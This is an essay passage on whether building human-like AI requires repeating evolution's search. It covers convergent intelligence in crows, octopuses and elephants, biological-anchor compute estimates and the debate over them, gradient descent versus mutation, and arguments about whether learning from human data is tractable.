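Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive each other to protect hidden food. Parrots do about as well as crows on many problem-solving tests. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

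The great apes are poor evidence of this kind, although they are the most like us. Our line split from that of chimpanzees only about six million years ago, so both probably inherited most of our shared abilities from a common ancestor.

Birds and mammals could behave similarly because they inherited the same brain circuits from a common ancestor. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared the developing brains of chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals process what they see and hear through similar circuits, but the neurons in them form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. This suggests they evolved the circuits separately. The study is more direct evidence about how brains handle sensory information than about how crows solve problems.

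These cases also limit how wide the gaps could have been, because each lineage could search only with its own members. If the octopus's ancestors were as numerous as our most generous estimate for our own, their blind search could have covered about 69 bits. A much wider gap between the worm-like ancestor and the octopus would have required a second stroke of luck, which our existence does not make likely. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count convergence as evidence that getting from early nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants was not exceedingly hard.

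### Luck before and after the clever animals

Convergence can't rule out luck that all these lineages shared. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, and that every clever animal inherited one. The worm-like ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If early neurons had an equally important feature by accident, comparing octopuses and crows would not reveal that luck, because both inherited the feature.

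Lineages can also share luck after they separate. Suppose large brains became worthwhile on land only after an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Crows, elephants and humans would then all have benefited from the same asteroid, although it would be less likely to explain the large brains of octopuses.

These animals may also not have been on the way to anything like a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't easily extend to other tasks. An octopus brain might likewise be good at what octopuses do but impossible to develop much further. Shulman therefore leaves open that human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, that there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or that the common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to build on.

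As far as anyone knows, human-like intelligence evolved only once. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the odds must therefore be very low, since perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth. Carl Sagan replied that if there are enough routes to intelligence, the combined chance can be high even when each route is very unlikely. Mayr's count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species intelligent enough to make such a count will usually find only itself. If such species appeared once every 100 million years on average, the chance of a second one within 300,000 years of the first would be 0.3 per cent.

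Humans may also have prevented other lineages from evolving similar intelligence. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are a possible example, though researchers still debate why they disappeared. They were too closely related to us to count as an independent success, but if their abilities developed separately after our lineages split, the final stage of evolving such intelligence can't have been very hard.

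Mills and colleagues also cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. That makes a wide gap less likely, but the precursors might still have had to combine in an improbable way. Suppose this combination required 60 bits that were useless separately. The apes and humans of the last ten million years could have covered 42 bits by blind search, so a planet with similar apes would have had about one chance in 260,000 of making the step in that time. If all $10^{22}$ planets had such apes, the step would still have happened on about $4 \times 10^{16}$ of them, and the people there would have found clever animals but no other species like themselves.

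## Does a machine that learns from data have to repeat evolution's search?

However much evolution spent on finding the human brain, nobody has had to spend it again, because every child inherits the result. Whether an engineer would have to repeat the search depends on what the engineer starts with, so it helps to compare three people:

- *The child* inherits a genome with rules for growing a brain, and learns the rest from experience.
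- *The breeder* is an engineer who reruns natural selection on a computer, starting from simple simulated organisms.
- *The copier* is an engineer who trains a program on text, pictures and other data that human minds produced.

A child inherits the design for a mind. A breeder has to search for one, and if failed attempts give no hint of how close they came, the breeder can only try one variant after another. A copier watches how people behave and tries to do the same. The Ingenia theorem is about the copier. Dr. Ingenia samples situations and the ways people behave in them, but never breeds anything or reads a genome. The huge number of trials available to evolution is therefore relevant mainly to the breeder.

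### What each of them would pay

Joe Carlsmith summarizes his review of the brain's processing power in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. A person aged 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so childhood and youth come to

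$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The range he finds most plausible, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, gives totals of $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. Cotra also counts from birth to age 32 and arrives at about $10^{28}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her forecast. Her figure is higher because it is for training a machine, and the things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

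For the copier, the largest published estimate as of September 2025 was about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which the same institute calculated for xAI's Grok 4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports that the computation available for the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, the largest runs of autumn 2026 would use around $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

The table converts these totals into running time on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars and performs $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second.

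| Computation | FLOP | Time on Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | $10^{24}$ | 1 month |
| Training Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 40 years |
| All ape and human brains in our lineage, last ten million years | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | 240 billion years |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 8 million billion years |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as a human childhood and youth, but only one 200-trillionth of the evolution anchor of $10^{41}$ FLOP. No one could supply the energy to repeat evolution's search at that scale. Current AI chips perform on the order of $10^{12}$ FLOP per joule, so $10^{41}$ FLOP would use $10^{29}$ joules. Earth receives that much energy in 25,000 years, by Erdil's figure for its energy budget.

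### Does evolution's total set an upper limit?

Cotra treats $10^{41}$ FLOP as close to the most that building such a system could require. Her forecast gave 80 per cent of the weight to anchors with medians between $10^{28}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP, 10 per cent to the evolution anchor, and 10 per cent to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, calls the evolution anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound" in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. The reasoning is that once people can afford one method of reaching a goal, somebody will probably reach it by that method or a cheaper one, so the bound doesn't depend on anyone using the expensive method.

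Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary dialogues. One character calculates that evolution used about $10^{43}$ operations and concludes that AGI must be a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that the number is irrelevant because engineers will use computation in a completely different way from evolution. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

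Yudkowsky adds that the estimate was bound to be too high. Rerunning evolution appeals to people mainly because it doesn't require them to know how to design a mind. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so anyone could have predicted that engineers would find methods that need less computation, even without knowing which ones.

These are good objections to using evolution's total to estimate what engineers will need, but weaker objections to using it as an upper limit. Open Philanthropy illustrates the difference with a bridge. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one like it, although a better design might need far fewer. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky makes a similar defence of Cotra's forecast as a whole, and says most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions she didn't make.

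Yudkowsky also answers the upper-limit version. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, he argues that an amount of computation is an upper limit only if the method works at all. He suspected that scaled-up versions of 2021's language models would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, the next model in OpenAI's series. This now looks wrong, because *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds that the trends linking performance to computation have mostly held up to 2026, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. But newer systems also use computation to reason before they answer, so they are not simply larger versions of the 2021 models.

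His answer is weaker against the evolution anchor than against the others, because natural selection has worked at least once. But the breeder doesn't know how often it would work. If only one planet in a thousand like ours produces a human-like mind, the breeder should expect to need about a thousand reruns, or $10^{44}$ FLOP, plus the computation to simulate the animals' surroundings. So $10^{41}$ FLOP is an upper limit only if evolution wasn't especially lucky and the simulated world can be simple.

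Yudkowsky was right that better methods would quickly reduce the computation needed for the same results. Cotra assumed that improved algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30 per cent more effective each year. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports that the actual gain in leading AI systems has been about 200 per cent a year, because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Over six years, 30 per cent a year makes computation about 5 times as effective, while 200 per cent makes it about 730 times as effective. Neither rate could have been calculated from the size of evolution's search, such as the number of worms that have ever lived.

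### Why a gradient learns more from each trial than a mutation

Engineers avoid much of the computation an evolutionary search would need by using gradients. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An evolutionary search changes some of them at random and checks whether the overall score improves. A gradient method calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter, then adjusts them all at once.

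Take a network with two parameters, both set to 1. It receives the inputs 1 and 3, multiplies each by its parameter and adds the results, which gives 4. The right answer is 10, so the squared error is 36. The slope of the squared error is

$$2 \times (4 - 10) \times 1 = -12 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times (4 - 10) \times 3 = -36$$

for the two parameters. Both should therefore go up, and the second should go up three times as much. Moving each by 0.05 times its slope makes them 1.6 and 2.8, and the network now answers $1.6 + 3 \times 2.8 = 10$. A random mutation would have been about as likely to make the answer worse as better.

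The gradient's advantage over random mutation grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a network has $N$ parameters and its error is the squared distance from their ideal settings. When $N$ is large, nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the direction of the ideal settings. Testing one mutant at a time and keeping the improvements takes about $3.4N$ trials to halve the distance, even with the best step size. For a million parameters, that is about 3.4 million trials. The gradient points straight at the ideal settings, so a single step of the right length reaches them. Calculating the gradient takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once, however many parameters there are.

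Real networks don't have such a simple error, and training them takes many steps. The comparison also slightly understates natural selection, since a sexual population can improve many genes at once. But selection still gets only one result from each animal's life, while a language model gets a correction for every word it predicts.

One of Cotra's anchors gives a rough idea of how much computation this could save. It assumes that engineers search for something with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and that they can use gradients. Epoch AI gives the anchor's median as about $10^{33}$ FLOP, a hundred million times less than the evolution anchor.

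Gradients don't help where small changes make no difference. In the version of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning, 19 correct connections are no better than none. A gradient method can climb a hill much faster than selection can, but it is no better at finding an isolated peak on a plain. If evolution crossed wide gaps by luck or by trying many variants, an engineer using gradients would face the same gaps unless the machine's design removed them.

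### Finding a mind and copying one

Even if evolution's search took an enormous amount of computation, copying the result could take very little. A solution to a hard SAT problem may take billions of years to find, but anyone who sees it can copy it in seconds.

Conversely, something can be easy to find but practically impossible to copy from its behaviour. Someone can choose a secret encryption key by tossing a coin 128 times, but an outsider who sees only messages and their encrypted versions may have to try on the order of $2^{128}$ keys (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) to learn to encrypt messages the same way.

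The amount of computation evolution used therefore has no direct bearing on the Ingenia theorem. Learning human behaviour from examples might be intractable even if evolution found the brain easily, and it might take very little computation even if evolution needed all of its $10^{41}$ FLOP.

The theorem doesn't rule out the way children learn, although they seem a better counterexample because they learn partly from examples of human behaviour, using about $10^{24}$ FLOP. As Guerzhoy's objection implies, the proof covers only methods that work for every distribution a computer can sample efficiently, but a child only needs one that works for human beings. A child's brain starts out suited to learning what humans do, and the genome supplies much of the method, in at most 930 million bits if we count only the DNA known to be under selection.

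The copier has to get a suitable bias from somewhere else. It could come from the network's design, from the training data or from trial and error by researchers. Nobody has shown that finding such a bias is as hard as evolving a brain, or that it is easy.

### The decoy reply

Van Rooij and colleagues call today's AI systems decoys because engineers must either use a tractable method, which can't solve the problem, or stop an intractable one before it finishes. A decoy may look human in casual tests, but it will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", and careful tests will expose it.

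This leaves out the possibility that an intractable method still finishes, as evolution's did if its search took a lot of computation, but no more than was available. The theorem can't rule this out for engineers, because it doesn't specify how much computation the problem takes at human size.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of failure, because at any fixed error rate above zero it grows exponentially with the length of the description. If a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are about $10^{301}$ possible situations, and a system that fails in one in a million of them still fails in about $10^{295}$. By this standard, one person could be a decoy of another. It is more informative to ask how often a system goes wrong in situations that actually arise, and how badly.

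Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces. If engineers could tractably approximate each capacity, such as language or reasoning, and tractably combine the pieces, they would have a tractable way to build the whole. So if building the whole is intractable, at least one of those steps must be too, though the argument doesn't establish which. Van Rooij and colleagues think that capacities such as language are intractable even on their own.

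Their advice to test AI systems more severely is sensible. They cite cases where apparent abilities turned out to depend on how researchers measured them. But they also suggest that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If every success counts as evidence of a weak test, no result could count against the claim that the systems are decoys. Critics and supporters would need to agree in advance on which test would settle the matter.

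### What can existing systems tell us about the search?

As of 2026, AI systems can do a lot of work that people do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, to show that they can do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing number that take hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimates the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes about half the time. For the strongest model METR had measured, the estimate was 16 hours or more, and METR considers its current tasks too short to measure longer spans reliably.

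A system can complete a task without having a human-like mind, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where results are easy to check. So people can reasonably disagree about whether these systems count as human-like.

If these systems do count as human-like, engineers have produced something human-like with less than $10^{28}$ FLOP, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the evolution anchor. The amount of computation evolution used would then be no reason to think that building a mind takes more than engineers have. If the systems don't count, they are no evidence about how much computation building a human-like mind takes, and someone could still think the amount is astronomical. A system might also match people in some capacities and not in others, and the computation used to build it would then be evidence only about the capacities it matches.

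But even if the systems are fully human-like, the small amount of computation used to train them doesn't show that evolution's search needed little. They learned from the words and pictures of people whose brains evolution had already produced. Copying a table of logarithms takes little work, even if somebody spent twenty years calculating it. In the same way, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP may be the computation needed to make a copy, just as $10^{24}$ FLOP is the computation needed to grow up once you have a human genome. The data also contain discoveries people made over thousands of years, which no newborn brain contains and evolution never had to find.

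Systems that learn without human examples would be better evidence about the search itself. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about five million games against itself, without studying any human games. But Go has a fixed board and exact rules, and a computer can easily tell who has won. AlphaGo Zero's designers also chose a kind of network and a training method that suited the game, so the system still depended partly on the work of evolved minds.

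Researchers could extend this approach by training systems in simulated worlds, with no text or other traces of people, and measuring how the computation required grows as the tasks become more varied. If such systems learned to reason and communicate with about as much computation as today's models use, that would suggest that the search for a mind is tractable, at least when human engineers guide it. If the computation grew exponentially and progress stopped well short of human abilities, that would suggest that today's systems owe much of their success to copying people.
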